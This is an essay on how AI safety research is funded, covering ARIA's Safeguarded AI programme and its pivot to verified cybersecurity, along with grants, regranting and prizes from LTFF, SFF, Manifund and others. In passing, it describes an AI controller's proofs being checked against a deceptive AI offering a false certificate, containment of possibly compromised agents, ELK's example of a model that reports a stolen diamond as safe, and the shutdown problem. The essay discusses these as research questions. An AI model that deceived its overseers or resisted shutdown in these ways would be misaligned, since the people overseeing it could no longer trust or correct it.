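In 2024, while MIRI was turning from mathematics to policy, the British research agency ARIA began funding mathematics that few machine-learning researchers had tried to apply to AI safety. Parliament created ARIA by statute, and the agency puts one director in charge of each programme. The director publishes a thesis explaining what the programme will try to show, then directs the choice of projects. ARIA committed £59 million to one director's plan, whereas Open Philanthropy had consulted four advisers and eight outside reviewers before giving MIRI half a million dollars.

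The programme's director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad". Before joining ARIA, he co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and worked at Twitter. He has spent five years working out how mathematics could guarantee that AI is reliable.

ARIA looks for programmes that could bring very large benefits and probably wouldn't happen without its support. Dalrymple's plan easily met the second condition. In ARIA's 2024 thesis, he wrote that very little research aimed at quantitative safety guarantees, even within AI safety, because most people thought them "either impossible or impracticable". An ordinary review panel would probably have rejected the plan because of this doubt, but the doubt was part of ARIA's reason for funding it, since other funders were unlikely to.

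Dalrymple objected that existing methods only sample an AI system's behaviour. If testers put 10,000 randomly chosen questions to a model and see no unsafe answers, they can be 95% confident that it answers fewer than about 0.03% of such questions unsafely. But users will ask other kinds of questions, and will connect models to software that calls them repeatedly in ways nobody tested. Dalrymple wanted a limit on the probability of harm that holds for every plausible starting condition, including untested ones.

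### How a gatekeeper might run an electricity grid

His answer was a "gatekeeper", a system that lets another AI act only if there is a proof that its actions are safe enough. It needs a mathematical model of the AI's surroundings (the world model), a precise statement of what counts as safe (the specification), and a proof that the AI meets the specification within the model (the certificate). A small, trusted program checks the certificate.

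Dalrymple proposed balancing an electricity grid as one of the uses. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a grid operator wants a neural network to decide every few seconds how much power each battery and power station should supply. The grid runs at 50 hertz, but its frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, and a large fall can cause blackouts.

1. Engineers write the world model with help from AI assistants. It includes equations for how the frequency responds to a shortage, and probabilities for different levels of demand. Nobody can give a sensible probability for some events, such as a damaged cable, so the model just lists them as possible and the proof has to cover the worst of them.

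2. The engineers write the specification. It might require that the chance of the frequency leaving the range from 49.5 to 50.5 hertz during the next hour is at most 1 in 100,000.

3. Developers train the controller, and a powerful AI searches for a certificate. One type of certificate gives every state of the grid a risk score. The score is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever the frequency is out of range. From any state, the controller's choices must keep the expected score at the next step no higher than the present one. If the grid starts with a score of 0.00001, the chance of ever leaving the range is then at most 1 in 100,000, because a score that doesn't rise on average can't often grow 100,000-fold.

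4. The checker confirms that the score has these properties, and the operator switches the controller on. A monitor compares sensor readings with the world model. If they stop matching, a simpler backup controller takes over.

Finding a suitable score may be extremely hard, but checking one is much easier, so the operator doesn't have to trust the AI that found it. If a deceptive AI proposed a false certificate, a sound checker would reject it.

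However, the certificate covers only the world model. If thousands of households have installed solar panels that the model leaves out, the proof is still valid but the real grid may behave differently.

### Mathematics from a forum

Dalrymple had outlined an early version of the plan on the Alignment Forum in December 2022, and some of the mathematics is also connected to the forum. The grid's world model has to combine probabilities, such as those for demand, with possibilities that have no assigned probability, such as the damaged cable. It can do this by using a set of probability distributions instead of one, and requiring the guarantee to hold for all of them.

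Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published a theory with this kind of structure on the Alignment Forum in 2021. Their motivation was entirely AI safety, according to ARIA's thesis. Matteo Mio and two colleagues independently presented much the same structure at a logic conference that year. Dalrymple listed how to unify the two versions among the programme's first questions.

A typical machine-learning reviewer would have struggled with both versions. A logician would probably have known the conference paper but not the forum post, and might have distrusted the post without reading it. Dalrymple knew both, which is a good argument for letting someone like him choose. The coincidence suggests that Kosoy and Appel had found a natural mathematical object, though it doesn't show that the object makes AI safer.

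### The objections Dalrymple expected

Dalrymple designed each main part of the programme to answer one objection. Many people doubt that anyone can state formally what "safe" means in the real world. He replied that experts could do so for particular systems with better tools and help from AI. He also wanted early applications to be in areas that scientists already understand and can measure, where the main difficulty is the number of interacting parts. The grid fits that description, and his reply is convincing for control systems. But it leaves out general chatbots, which are how most people use AI, because nobody can list all the ways an answer might harm someone.

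Others might accept the specification but expect a provably safe AI to perform too badly to compete. Dalrymple planned to test this by training a controller for a complex system in simulation. The controller was meant to have a safety guarantee and still outperform controllers without one. This was a sensible test, but in 2024 he had no such result.

Even if the technology works, companies may prefer ordinary AI. Dalrymple hoped to address this partly by getting an organisation to use a gatekeeper in practice, and partly with a simple game in which two powers each choose between unrestricted AI and AI with guarantees. Their choice depends on how many years of research the safe route takes and how much of unrestricted AI's economic value it provides in the meantime. Dalrymple put the current perception at 30 years and 3%, and with those figures neither side wants a deal. He thought a successful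 programme might change this to 13 years and 6%. Each side would then prefer the safe route as long as the other took it too, so an agreement could last. These figures are assumptions, but they explain why he thought a fairly small British programme might influence the whole world just by changing what governments believed was possible.

A reliable way to make AI meet any specification would also help someone with a harmful specification. Dalrymple therefore wanted the machine-learning team to work in secret under strict security, while the mathematicians published everything.

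ARIA invited public comments on the first version of the thesis in February 2024. In response, Dalrymple kept the goal but changed parts of the plan. He scheduled the call for proposals on applying the technology earlier, so that users' needs could influence the rest of the programme, and he accepted some weaker guarantees that become exact only with unlimited computing power.

### How the director chooses

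ARIA's rules give its directors a good deal of power without leaving them entirely alone. The February 2025 call, for teams to build the programme's software and user interfaces, is a typical example. Experts inside and outside ARIA review the proposals to inform the decision, the director directs the selection, and colleagues hear the reasons before it becomes final. Anyone with a conflict of interest, including the director, must stay out of decisions about the applicant concerned. There are six criteria:

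1. "Worth Shooting For". The project adds something unique to the programme and could be transformative.
2. "Differentiated". The approach differs from technology that others are selling, funding or developing.
3. "Well defined". The plan is feasible, in a logical order and backed by data or a strong scientific rationale, with realistic costs.
4. "Responsible". The team has identified the main ethical, legal and regulatory risks.
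5. "Intrinsic motivation". The team knows the problem deeply, has advanced skills and wants to work on it for its own sake.
6. "Benefit to the UK". Most of the work happens in Britain, or there is a strong reason for doing it elsewhere.

None of the six mentions publications. ARIA did want applicants to have "a compelling track record" of delivering unusual software, but a self-employed programmer can have such a record.

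ARIA also expects proposals to "spike", or be very strong on some criteria and weaker on others. Suppose one proposal scores 5 out of 5 for ambition and 2 for its plan, and another scores 3 for both. A funder that requires at least 3 on each criterion would reject the first, but a director looking for spikes might choose it. The NSF, by contrast, requires every proposal to meet both of its criteria.

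The director considers the projects as a set and can pick one that fills a gap even if it would not win on its own. This can help unusual research, but it also makes a rejection harder to learn from, since a good proposal may lose only because it duplicates another.

The rules allow a wide range of methods and applicants, but applicants must work within the director's view of the subject. ARIA told them that it would not fund "notions of AI safety that do not include formal quantitative guarantees". That excluded most research on jailbreaks, interpretability and benchmarks, however good, much as Open Philanthropy's 2021 call had excluded agent foundations.

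Mathematicians who accepted the thesis had unusual freedom. Dalrymple expected them to change problems every few months, or even every month, if they found a better one. He planned to judge them largely by how much they built on one another's work, and partly by subjective review. This approach suits theory much better than the milestones that the UK AI Security Institute requires in its Alignment Project.

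The software teams faced a firmer test. ARIA would make a "go/no-go" decision on each after 12 months and close any project that had no viable way forward. Teams building the main software had to show that they could find out what the mathematicians needed and turn it into complete requirements. Interface teams had to design and test a small set of interfaces. Users' opinions would decide whether the interfaces had succeeded over the whole grant. A researcher with no academic reputation could pass these tests by being useful to colleagues.

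### Who received the money

| Part of the programme | Budget | Recipients | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Not stated in the lists of awards | 22 projects | 15 active and seven closed by August 2026 |
| Software and interfaces | £14.2 million | Three to six teams planned | Go/no-go decision due after a year |
| Law, economics and governance | £3.4 million | Six teams | Part of the programme's tooling |
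| Machine learning, first phase | £1 million | Up to five teams | Paid for 3.5 months of planning |
| Machine learning, second phase | £18 million | One nonprofit planned | Cancelled in 2025 |
| Applications, first phase | Not stated in the announcement | Nine teams | Allowed to finish, but with no second phase |
| Cybersecurity | £22 million | Eight projects | Announced in 2026 |

The theory projects were the least like mainstream AI safety research. Their leaders work on subjects such as category theory, which studies how mathematical structures fit together, and logics for programs that behave randomly. Sixteen of the 22 projects are at universities. ARIA lists the leaders of two others, David Corfield and Matteo Capucci, as independent researchers, and the remaining four projects belong to small organisations. Open Philanthropy gave no grants to independent researchers in its 2021 call.

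Kosoy won a grant for "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety" through the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience. This grant is the clearest case of ARIA paying for research with roots in the Alignment Forum. By August 2026 the project was one of seven that had closed. ARIA doesn't give reasons, and some of these projects may have finished. ARIA had planned to require new proposals from existing teams for a second phase of funding, so others may not have applied or may have been rejected. Three of the six projects outside universities had closed, compared with four of the 16 at universities, but with so few projects the difference could easily be chance.

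None of ARIA's six criteria for theorists included a publication record, but Dalrymple had read work in the applicants' field. The revised 2024 thesis cites work by the leaders of nine of the 22 theory projects. Work by five of the nine, including Kosoy, was in a list of questions drawn up before the programme's first workshop in December 2023. A director who knows a small field well will naturally fund many of the people he cites, but applicants whose work he already knew had an advantage that wasn't in the criteria. The advantage doesn't seem to have lasted, since four of those nine projects had closed by August 2026, compared with three of the other 13.

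The six governance teams were even less academic. Four were organisations outside universities, including the Institute for Law & AI, which proposed research on AI that follows the law, and the AI & Democracy Foundation. Markus Brill, at Warwick, is studying how to combine many people's opinions about acceptable risk, a problem that economists and computer scientists have long studied in elections. Find a Tender, the British government's listing of public contracts, lists £3.4 million for this part of the programme.

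The nine application teams looked for places where a gatekeeper might be useful. Two were led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of the Oxford teams studies AI that runs business processes, using an existing verification program called PRISM. Another team, from the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains before it built its models. The interviews were closer to market research than to the mathematics of the theory projects, but a proof would be useless if its specification ignored how people ship medicines.

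### The £18 million that nobody won

The machine-learning award was to be the programme's largest single grant. In April 2025 ARIA invited proposals for a new or existing nonprofit to build AI that could write world models, find certificates and train controllers simple enough to verify. Companies and universities could set up a separate nonprofit but couldn't host the work themselves, because ARIA didn't expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. Applicants also had to find at least £3.6 million from other funders.

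ARIA offered up to five teams a total of £1 million for three and a half months of planning. The teams could discuss their plans with Dalrymple and with Yoshua Bengio, the programme's scientific director. Other teams could also enter the full competition, and ARIA warned that it might not fund any team.

Applicants had to explain how their results would improve over two years, and how much would have come anyway from general progress in AI. The second question soon applied to the whole award, because by autumn Dalrymple expected commercial models to gain many of the needed abilities without his help. He thought he would more likely than not reject every applicant. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, he recalls telling this to Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and to ARIA's chief technology officer. The technology officer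 asked why they didn't stop at once, and the chief executive agreed.

The application deadline was then close. The April call had set it for 1 October, so unless the date had moved, ARIA made the decision about two months before the interview.

Few public funders could drop their largest award after a couple of conversations. The decision saved £18 million that might have gone to something companies were about to sell. But it also hurt applicants. The planning grants covered some teams' time, but others may have written long proposals and persuaded donors to promise millions for a competition that was then cancelled. Applicants who expect sudden changes may put less work into the next proposal or ask for more money up front.

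Dalrymple's forecast has held up fairly well so far. In a test that ARIA cites, general-purpose models received 12,504 formal specifications and had to write a program for each, with a proof that the program met the specification. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in one programming language designed for verification, 44% in a second and 27% in a third. Because the specifications were already written, the test shows that AI can do much of the proving, but not that it can decide what needs proof or model a power grid accurately. The cancelled award would also have paid for work on those two problems.

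The decision also removed one of the main users of the software teams' work. That work was supposed to meet requirements from the machine-learning team, which was due to approve them in May 2026, but by then there was no machine-learning team.

### Nora Ammann and the move to cybersecurity

Dalrymple later became a technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director. She had worked on the programme since before it began and, according to ARIA, had effectively been running it with him. ARIA did not change the tooling teams' contracts or objectives.

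ARIA has moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools. Its new thesis, published in May 2026, gives two reasons for the change of direction. The first, also given in the November interview, is that AI had advanced faster than expected. The second is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Dalrymple hadn't mentioned this in the interview, where ARIA described its conviction in the programme's vision as unchanged.

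The second reason does more damage to the original thesis than the first, which was only that faster progress meant somebody else would build part of the gatekeeper. Dalrymple's plan depended on rival powers agreeing to use guaranteed AI. Without that agreement, even a perfectly demonstrated gatekeeper would have restrained only the AIs whose owners installed it. Ammann therefore turned to making society harder to harm.

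ARIA gave a related reason for ending the search for applications in energy, medicine and transport. Dalrymple had hoped to show developers a safer way to offer powerful AI than letting anyone chat with it. But companies had since made such AI widely available, which he had thought might not happen.

In the new plan, AI agents write software and prove that it meets its specification, while people concentrate on checking that the specification is right. The first application is cybersecurity. An attacker who works only over a network has to find an input that makes a program do something its designers didn't intend. If a proof rules out all such behaviour, no such input exists. Ammann's team excludes attacks that trick people or tamper with equipment, which no proof about software can stop.

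Verified software has been too expensive for wide use. ARIA gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to verify. At that rate, a team of four would verify about 160 lines in six weeks.

The new cybersecurity teams work in eight-week cycles. A "blue team" spends six weeks building and verifying a component, and then an independent "red team" spends a week trying to break in. In the last week, the blue team studies the red team's report and picks a harder target. The programme includes a red team because proofs have limits, as ARIA admits. A specification may be incomplete, and the designers may have overlooked a type of attack or relied on hardware that doesn't behave as they assumed.

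One suggested target keeps some of Dalrymple's original purpose. It is a verified system that gives an AI agent access only to the files, tools and networks it has explicit permission to use. ARIA assumes that an attacker may have taken control of the agent, so the proof covers the limits on the agent's access, not its intentions. Unlike the grid's gatekeeper, the system wouldn't predict the consequences of the agent's actions within those limits, so an agent with permission to send email could still send a cruel message.

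ARIA's six criteria have kept nearly the same names, but some have changed in meaning. "Differentiated" now requires AI to do work that people couldn't do alone. "Intrinsic motivation" has become "Intrinsic motivation and team strength". ARIA calls the quality and ambition of the team its central investment, because the targets change every two months. ARIA also wants a credible route to real use and will not consider projects that stop at research prototypes. Applicants describe what they have built, verified or deployed, and ARIA cares more about demonstrated ability than conventional prestige.

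ARIA first offered £20 million for three to six blue teams and one red team. It has since announced that it will give £22 million to eight projects, including work on containing AI agents and on code that runs on millions of Android devices. It also accepts proposals from more blue teams on a rolling basis, reviews them every quarter and may choose none in a given round. Each award is worth £2.5 million to £3.5 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

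### How unusual the programme was

The 2024 programme was very unusual for machine learning. A reviewer from one of the main conferences could have judged a trained controller but not most of the theory projects, and might reasonably have questioned the relevance of string diagrams to AI. ARIA funded the research without first asking for a benchmark.

ARIA's programme was much more ordinary for formal methods and category theory. Most of the theorists had university posts, and though they would have been unusual applicants to Schmidt Sciences, they would have been familiar to the NSF, whose safety programme also drew heavily on formal methods. ARIA therefore weakened machine learning's advantage mostly by helping another established discipline, as the NSF had. Kosoy's is the only theory project that is clearly forum-native research. ARIA lists its awards but not its applications, so outsiders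 cannot calculate its selection ratio.

Still, the programme probably did more for unfashionable work than one would guess from the count of forum-native grants. Independent researchers could win funding, theorists could change direction, and Dalrymple was as willing to take mathematics from a forum post as from a conference paper. Few of the mathematicians it funded would otherwise have had much reason to think about AI safety. The 22 theory projects are a large addition to an area where very few people were working.

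The programme's work has become easier to evaluate since then, though more so for security engineers than for machine-learning researchers. Evaluators can see whether a blue team's proof passes the checker and whether a red team gets in. ARIA has also asked whether organisations will adopt the software. These are better tests than a benchmark score because the red team isn't limited to a fixed list of attacks, but they leave little room for someone studying what an ideal reasoner would do. ARIA had committed the theory money by May 2026, so a new applicant with Kosoy's interests would have found only the cybersecurity call open.

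### Whether another director could do it

ARIA's procedures are fairly easy to copy. Another funder could let one director write a thesis, publish the objections it has to overcome, take advice from experts and stop projects that fail an early test. It could also require the director to justify each choice to colleagues, as ARIA does. None of this requires an Act of Parliament, though a funder that answers to many donors may find it harder to accept sudden changes.

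The right person is much harder to find. Dalrymple knew category theory, software engineering and the Alignment Forum well enough to see connections between them, and he was willing to base his programme on an idea that most experts considered impractical. A director with the same powers and a background in language models would probably have funded interpretability and benchmarks. Giving a director this freedom makes the funding follow that person's judgement more closely, so whether it favours theory or experiments, and whether it helps unfashionable research, depends on whom the funder appoints.

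Ammann's succession shows that such a programme can continue under a new director with its tools and much of its staff intact. But Ammann had helped to build the programme, so her succession doesn't show that an outsider could have taken over. The choice of cybersecurity also suited ARIA's new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who had led the American military programme that Dalrymple and Ammann cite as proof that verified software can resist attack. Dalrymple was already considering a verified firewall before Fisher arrived, and there is no sign that she imposed the change, but having a chief executive who had seen the method work probably made it easier.

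A programme that relies on one director's judgement is also exposed to his mistakes. Dalrymple misjudged how fast AI would improve and how likely governments were to cooperate, and both errors affected teams that had planned their work around his thesis. A committee might have made the same forecasts, since progress surprised many people. A strength of ARIA's system was that it let him admit the first error quickly, before it had cost £18 million. But this depended on his willingness to abandon part of his own plan, which no selection rule can guarantee in a director.

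## Paying for research published on forums

Dalrymple could use mathematics from an Alignment Forum post because he happened to know the subject. A few smaller funders and prize organisers have routinely treated forum posts as evidence of ability, even when the writer has no academic record. They judge the work largely by the opinions of a small group of other researchers, many of whom use the same sites.

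### Living costs from the Long-Term Future Fund

In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave Adam Shimi $60,000 for a year of independent alignment research. The LTFF's *May 2021* gives the purpose as a career change from theoretical computer science to AI, and doesn't name a paper or theorem he had to produce. That is sensible, because someone entering a new subject can't yet promise a result in it.

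Fund managers wrote long explanations of many grants from that period under their own names, so readers could see who had supported a grant and why. Applicants who disliked the attention could ask for anonymity or for an introduction to a private donor. According to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues in *April 2023*, 52 of the 327 grants the LTFF paid between January 2022 and April 2023 went to people who asked it not to publish a report.

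The LTFF also became much harder to get money from. The acceptance rates in its payout reports leave out desk rejections, which are applications that managers turn down almost at once (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *Long-Term Future Fund*; later Zhang, Parikh and colleagues).

| Period | Grants paid | Total | Average grant | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August–December 2021 | 34 | $2.1 million | $61,000 | 54% |
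| January 2022–April 2023 | 327 | $12.2 million | $37,000 | 50% |
| May 2023–March 2024 | 141 | $5.4 million | $38,000 | 24% |

Between the second and third periods, applications rose from perhaps 55 or 60 a month to 75, while grants fell from 20 a month to 13. Managers may have had less money or received weaker applications.

A $38,000 grant supports one person for four or five months, by the LTFF's estimate of what a year of work costs. A theorist who lives on such grants has to apply again before they have much to show, and can finish a forum post in that time more easily than a journal paper. The short grants therefore encourage people to keep publishing on forums, where the fund's managers already read their work.

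The managers relied heavily on judgement. In a comment on the 2023 report, Long-Term Future Fund staff guessed that they explicitly estimated cost-effectiveness for only 5–20% of individual grants, though they had done so for whole classes of grant, including independent research.

They also funded academics. In December 2023 the same team launched a second fund, the ARM Fund, solely for AI risk. It lists earlier LTFF grants, including one of $200,000, about five times the average, to pay for computing in David Krueger's deep learning group at the University of Cambridge.

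### How one admirer is enough

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has a formal method for funding research that most of its evaluators don't support. As a simplified example, suppose Jaan Tallinn has $3 million to give and trusts three Recommenders equally. One thinks the first $200,000 for a certain theorist would do more good than anything else on the list, while the other two would give the theorist nothing.

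If the three Recommenders voted, the theorist would lose two to one. SFF instead lets each Recommender direct a share of the money to wherever they think the next dollar would do the most good, given what others have already contributed. The Recommender who admires the theorist therefore gives the theorist $200,000 and the rest of the share to other applicants. A second Recommender who also liked the theorist would see that the need was already met and fund someone else.

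The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* describes the aim as "funding things that at least one recommender is excited to fund". Recommenders can still dissuade one another, because they meet to discuss applicants and then revise their figures. They choose what to discuss by approval voting, in which each person votes for as many topics as they like.

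An applicant's chances thus depend heavily on whom SFF invites as evaluators. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists the blogger Scott Alexander, Benjamin Todd and Deger Turan among those for the main track. None of them was among the four people SFF named for that track in 2025, two of whom lead MIRI. James Payor, whose lemma Critch had used, received his recommendation in 2025. Longterm Wiki also lists $79,000 for the Agent Foundations Field Network. Both might have done worse a year earlier, although their support may have come from the evaluators outside MIRI.

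Recommenders declare their conflicts of interest. In at least one earlier round, those with a conflict could answer questions about an applicant but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and couldn't fund that applicant. Such a rule stops recommenders from funding their own organisations, but it does less to limit the influence of shared taste, because a colleague with the same views can fund the applicant instead.

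The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also considers people it already knows without an application. In 2024 it set up an Initiative Committee to make grants that nobody has proposed, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. It has also begun publishing a list, for other donors, of grants its evaluators would have made with more money (*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, 2025).

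The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to give $10–20 million in 2026 through a main track with six Recommenders, and the rest through smaller tracks and themed rounds, according to its *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. Applicants are guaranteed consideration only if they first win a Speculation Grant, a faster preliminary award. A theorist without a reputation therefore needs to find a supporter twice, first for the Speculation Grant and then in the main process. The fund plans to announce the results in the autumn.

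### Giving the budget to individuals

Regranting goes further by removing the committee. Manifund, a nonprofit, raises money from donors and gives chosen individuals, called regrantors, budgets to spend as they see fit. Each regrantor had at least $100,000 in the 2025 programme, mostly for grants of $5,000 to $50,000, according to Manifund (2025). Manifund's *Where regrantors give* covers 331 grants worth $5.1 million since the programme began, an average of about $15,000.

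The best-known success was in theoretical research. In August 2023, four regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, which works on singular learning theory. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that Timaeus later merged with an organisation called Resolution, and that Coefficient Giving then made a $160 million grant, its largest ever in AI safety. The regrantors had small budgets, but they noticed the group before the largest funder supported it on this scale.

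Manifund told this story while raising money, and Timaeus is one of 201 projects. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call also included singular learning theory, so it might have found Timaeus anyway. Most of the $160 million may have been for things Timaeus wasn't doing in 2023. Still, a large funder would have found the original $143,000 grant awkward to make, since the amount was probably too small to justify a long investigation, and the founders probably couldn't have provided it themselves.

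Regrantors don't necessarily prefer theory. The first ten for 2025 included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo and Joel Becker of METR, whose organisations are all known mainly for experiments on models.

In *Who we'd like as regrantors*, Manifund sought people with "taste, dealflow, and hustle" for its 2026 programme. Dealflow means hearing about promising opportunities, which depends a good deal on whom one knows. Manifund hoped to raise $2 million and give each regrantor $50,000, half the previous year's minimum budget. It also invited wealthy donors to join with their own money. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* mentions independent researchers among the recipients who are awkward to fund through a donor's usual charitable account.

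Manifund guards against favouritism mainly by publishing the regrantor's name, the recipient, the sum and the regrantor's written reasons, so that people can criticise a grant and judge regrantors by their past choices. People couldn't do this for the sizeable minority of LTFF recipients whose grants were anonymous. Publishing the reasons is less useful for theory, because most readers can't tell whether the mathematics was worth paying for.

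New programmes do not always bring new reviewers. *Find funding fast* describes a scheme for small AI safety grants whose first three reviewers were all Manifund regrantors. An applicant whom those three have already turned down gains little by applying to the scheme. *Find funding fast* also describes a programme of very small grants that Leo Gao launched on the day he first asked for help with it.

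### Prizes for finished work

A prize pays for work that already exists, so judges don't have to guess whether an unknown researcher will produce good work, but the researcher risks working unpaid.

| Prize | Entries | Total paid | Largest award |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2018 | Over 40, then 37, 12 and 10 | $60,000 | $7,500 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge, 2022 | 197 | $274,000 | $20,000 |
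| AI Alignment Awards, 2022–2023 | 118 | About $66,000 | $16,000 |

The AI Alignment Prize was the most closely tied to forums. Paul Christiano funded it, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev organised it. They accepted any technical, philosophical or strategic idea that its author had recently posted publicly. *Announcement* (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018) reports that they paid $15,000 in the first round instead of the planned $5,000 because there were so many good entries. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI won first prize for a taxonomy of the ways optimising a measure in place of the real goal goes wrong. He said that the post had been in his drafts for months, one-fifth written, and that the prize got him to finish it and start writing publicly. A collaborator later helped him turn it into a formal paper.

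Vanessa Kosoy won smaller awards in the first two rounds and then $7,500 in the third for a long essay on her learning-theoretic research agenda. Mowshowitz and Slepnev praised it for explaining her choice of problems in enough detail for others to disagree. Kosoy said that without the prize she would probably have written it much later or not at all, because she rarely published anything without substantial theorems. The essay is now the standard account of the agenda, and ARIA, a government agency, later funded her research under nearly the same name. That is an unusual outcome for a $7,500 prize, though it doesn't prove that the essay won her the grant.

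The number of entries fell in every round. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2019) ended the prize after the fourth round, though they thought it had stimulated a lot of good work. Slepnev added that the prize was small in money and prestige, and that nobody would do good safety research just for a chance at $5,000. The prize paid an average of about $600 per entry. Someone who worked on LessWrong had not entered because a winning entry seemed likely to take a month.

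The prize favoured people who already had an income. Eight of the 11 winning entries in the first two rounds came from research institutes or universities. Alexander Turner was an exception in the later rounds. He developed his ideas about limiting an AI's side effects in his spare time, at 5 to 10 hours a week, while studying and doing research on molecules. He won $2,500 and then $7,500. CHAI (2019), the Berkeley centre where he had been an intern, reported the second award as news, so the prize had some standing in a university.

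Readers also argued about whether the prize should reward people for work they would have done anyway. In the second round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave first prize to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter for a paper that one reader thought was under way before the prize. Christiano, it seems, replied that withholding such awards would only leave the money with him instead of a researcher. He also thought withholding them would push entrants to make their work look dependent on the prize. Open Philanthropy had taken the opposite view of the Future of Life Institute's grants, which it valued less when the recipients seemed likely to do the work anyway. Christiano's view is better for committed theorists who are short of money.

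### Tests that need no experiment

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, offered a prize with a more exact standard. It wanted a way to train a model to answer simple questions honestly whenever the model knows the answer. This is hard to do. If a burglar steals a diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the security camera, a model might detect the theft but still report that the diamond is safe, because a person watching the screen would believe it was.

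*Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training method that survived the counterexamples ARC's researchers had already described. For every method proposed until then, they had described a model that would pass the training and still give bad answers, despite having the information to give good ones. Entrants therefore had a definite target without needing to run an experiment, and the judges could reject a method by telling a consistent story in which it failed.

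The Alignment Research Center (ARC) divided $70,000 among eight of the 25 entrants in the first round. By the end, it had awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. No award exceeded $20,000, which was well below the top sum on offer. People can still disagree about whether a counterexample is realistic, and ARC deliberately considered the worst case, which may never arise in practice.

The AI Alignment Awards also asked for ideas about two open problems: how to design an AI that lets people shut it down, and how to stop an AI from learning a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. The organisers mainly wanted newcomers and asked for only 500 words. An early version of the rules provided for blind grading and gave no marks for past work. Half the marks were for how well the entry explained its contribution, and the rest were for understanding the problem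 and admitting limitations.

Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for a proof about shutdown, in which he considered two conditions that seem desirable. The first is that an agent choosing between actions with the same chance of shutdown should prefer the one that achieves more of its goal on average. The second is that the agent should prefer an action that achieves more whether or not shutdown happens, even if that action changes the chance of shutdown. An agent that meets the second condition won't sacrifice any of its goal to avoid being switched off.

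No agent can always meet both without preferring things in a circle. These invented numbers show why:

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| C | 10% | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

The first condition makes the agent prefer A to B and C to D, because the chances of shutdown are equal within each pair and A and C have the higher averages. The second makes it prefer B to C and D to A, because both of the separate scores are higher for B and D. Its preferences therefore form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, C to D and D to A.

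Anyone who knows a little probability can check the proof in a few minutes, but it does not show how much the result helps with safety. Nate Soares of MIRI, one of the judges, thought the result would be a useful tool because every proposed solution has to give up at least one of the conditions, and researchers can ask which one.

The same panel gave $6,000 to Ethan Perez and three colleagues for an entirely legible paper, in which language models wrote 154 datasets for testing other language models. AI Alignment Awards paid more than that for each of the two leading theoretical entries on shutdown.

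### Judges who know the problem and one another

The organisers of the AI Alignment Awards chose judges who had thought hard about the two problems. Soares had led the 2015 paper that set out the shutdown problem, and Lauro Langosco had led the first paper on the other. Their experience is the best argument for relying on reputation within a small group. John Wentworth, another judge, thought that Thane Ruthenis's proposal wasn't especially promising but showed an unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem, and Ruthenis still won $11,000. An ordinary conference has no way to reward an author for the understanding shown in an unpromising proposal.

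The same closeness can make a judge biased. The largest award, $16,000, went to Elliott Thornley, whose theorems generalise those in Soares's paper. Soares was well placed to see what they added, but he also had a reason to like work that builds on his. Blind grading doesn't help, because the judge can still see what the work is about.

Mainstream researchers objected to the panel while the contest was still open. In the comments on AI Alignment Awards' announcement, one person counted only one first-author paper at a top machine-learning conference among the four judges. Sam Bowman, a machine-learning researcher, expected the judging to be fair but thought that large sums, subjective criteria and a panel from a small circle would look "pretty fishy to established researchers". He was helping with another prize that had a partly numerical scoring guide, a more varied panel and outside reviewers.

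The organisers answered that few people had thought much about these problems, which were not yet defined well enough for numerical criteria. They also defended the judges' academic credentials, noting that Soares had more than 500 citations. The first commenter was unconvinced and guessed that over 60% of people in his lab would react badly.

A third critic, who had published on the shutdown problem, worried about bias within the field. He associated Soares and Wentworth with the view that only a scientific revolution could solve alignment, and wondered how they would treat less radical ideas. He also complained that forum readers preferred to discuss informal proposals and ignored papers with mathematical proofs. Some of those papers were his own, so he wasn't impartial, but his complaint shows that forums, like conferences, can fail to recognise the value of some research. Two of the main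 winners had proved theorems, which suggests that the judges were less likely to overlook mathematical work than he feared.

Popularity on a forum is a poor substitute for expert judgement, because a funder that only counted votes could end up favouring posts that are easy to agree with. Garrabrant entered four posts in the AI Alignment Prize's second round and found that readers' votes put them in the reverse of his own order. One reader said he had voted for posts that introduced new concepts because they were easier to endorse than one that gave advice.

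Organisers have ways of dealing with the clearest conflicts of interest. The Long-Term Future Fund disclosed that Evan Hubinger, one of its managers, did not vote on Shimi's grant. Perez had advised the AI Alignment Awards, so the organisers divided his team's money among the other three members. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, could not receive a prize from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) because he was on its board, according to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*.

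These measures work for direct ties such as employment or board membership. It is harder to exclude judges who are friends with entrants, or who have argued with them for years on the same site, without losing almost every qualified judge. A better check would be to send a sample of entries to logicians or economists as well.

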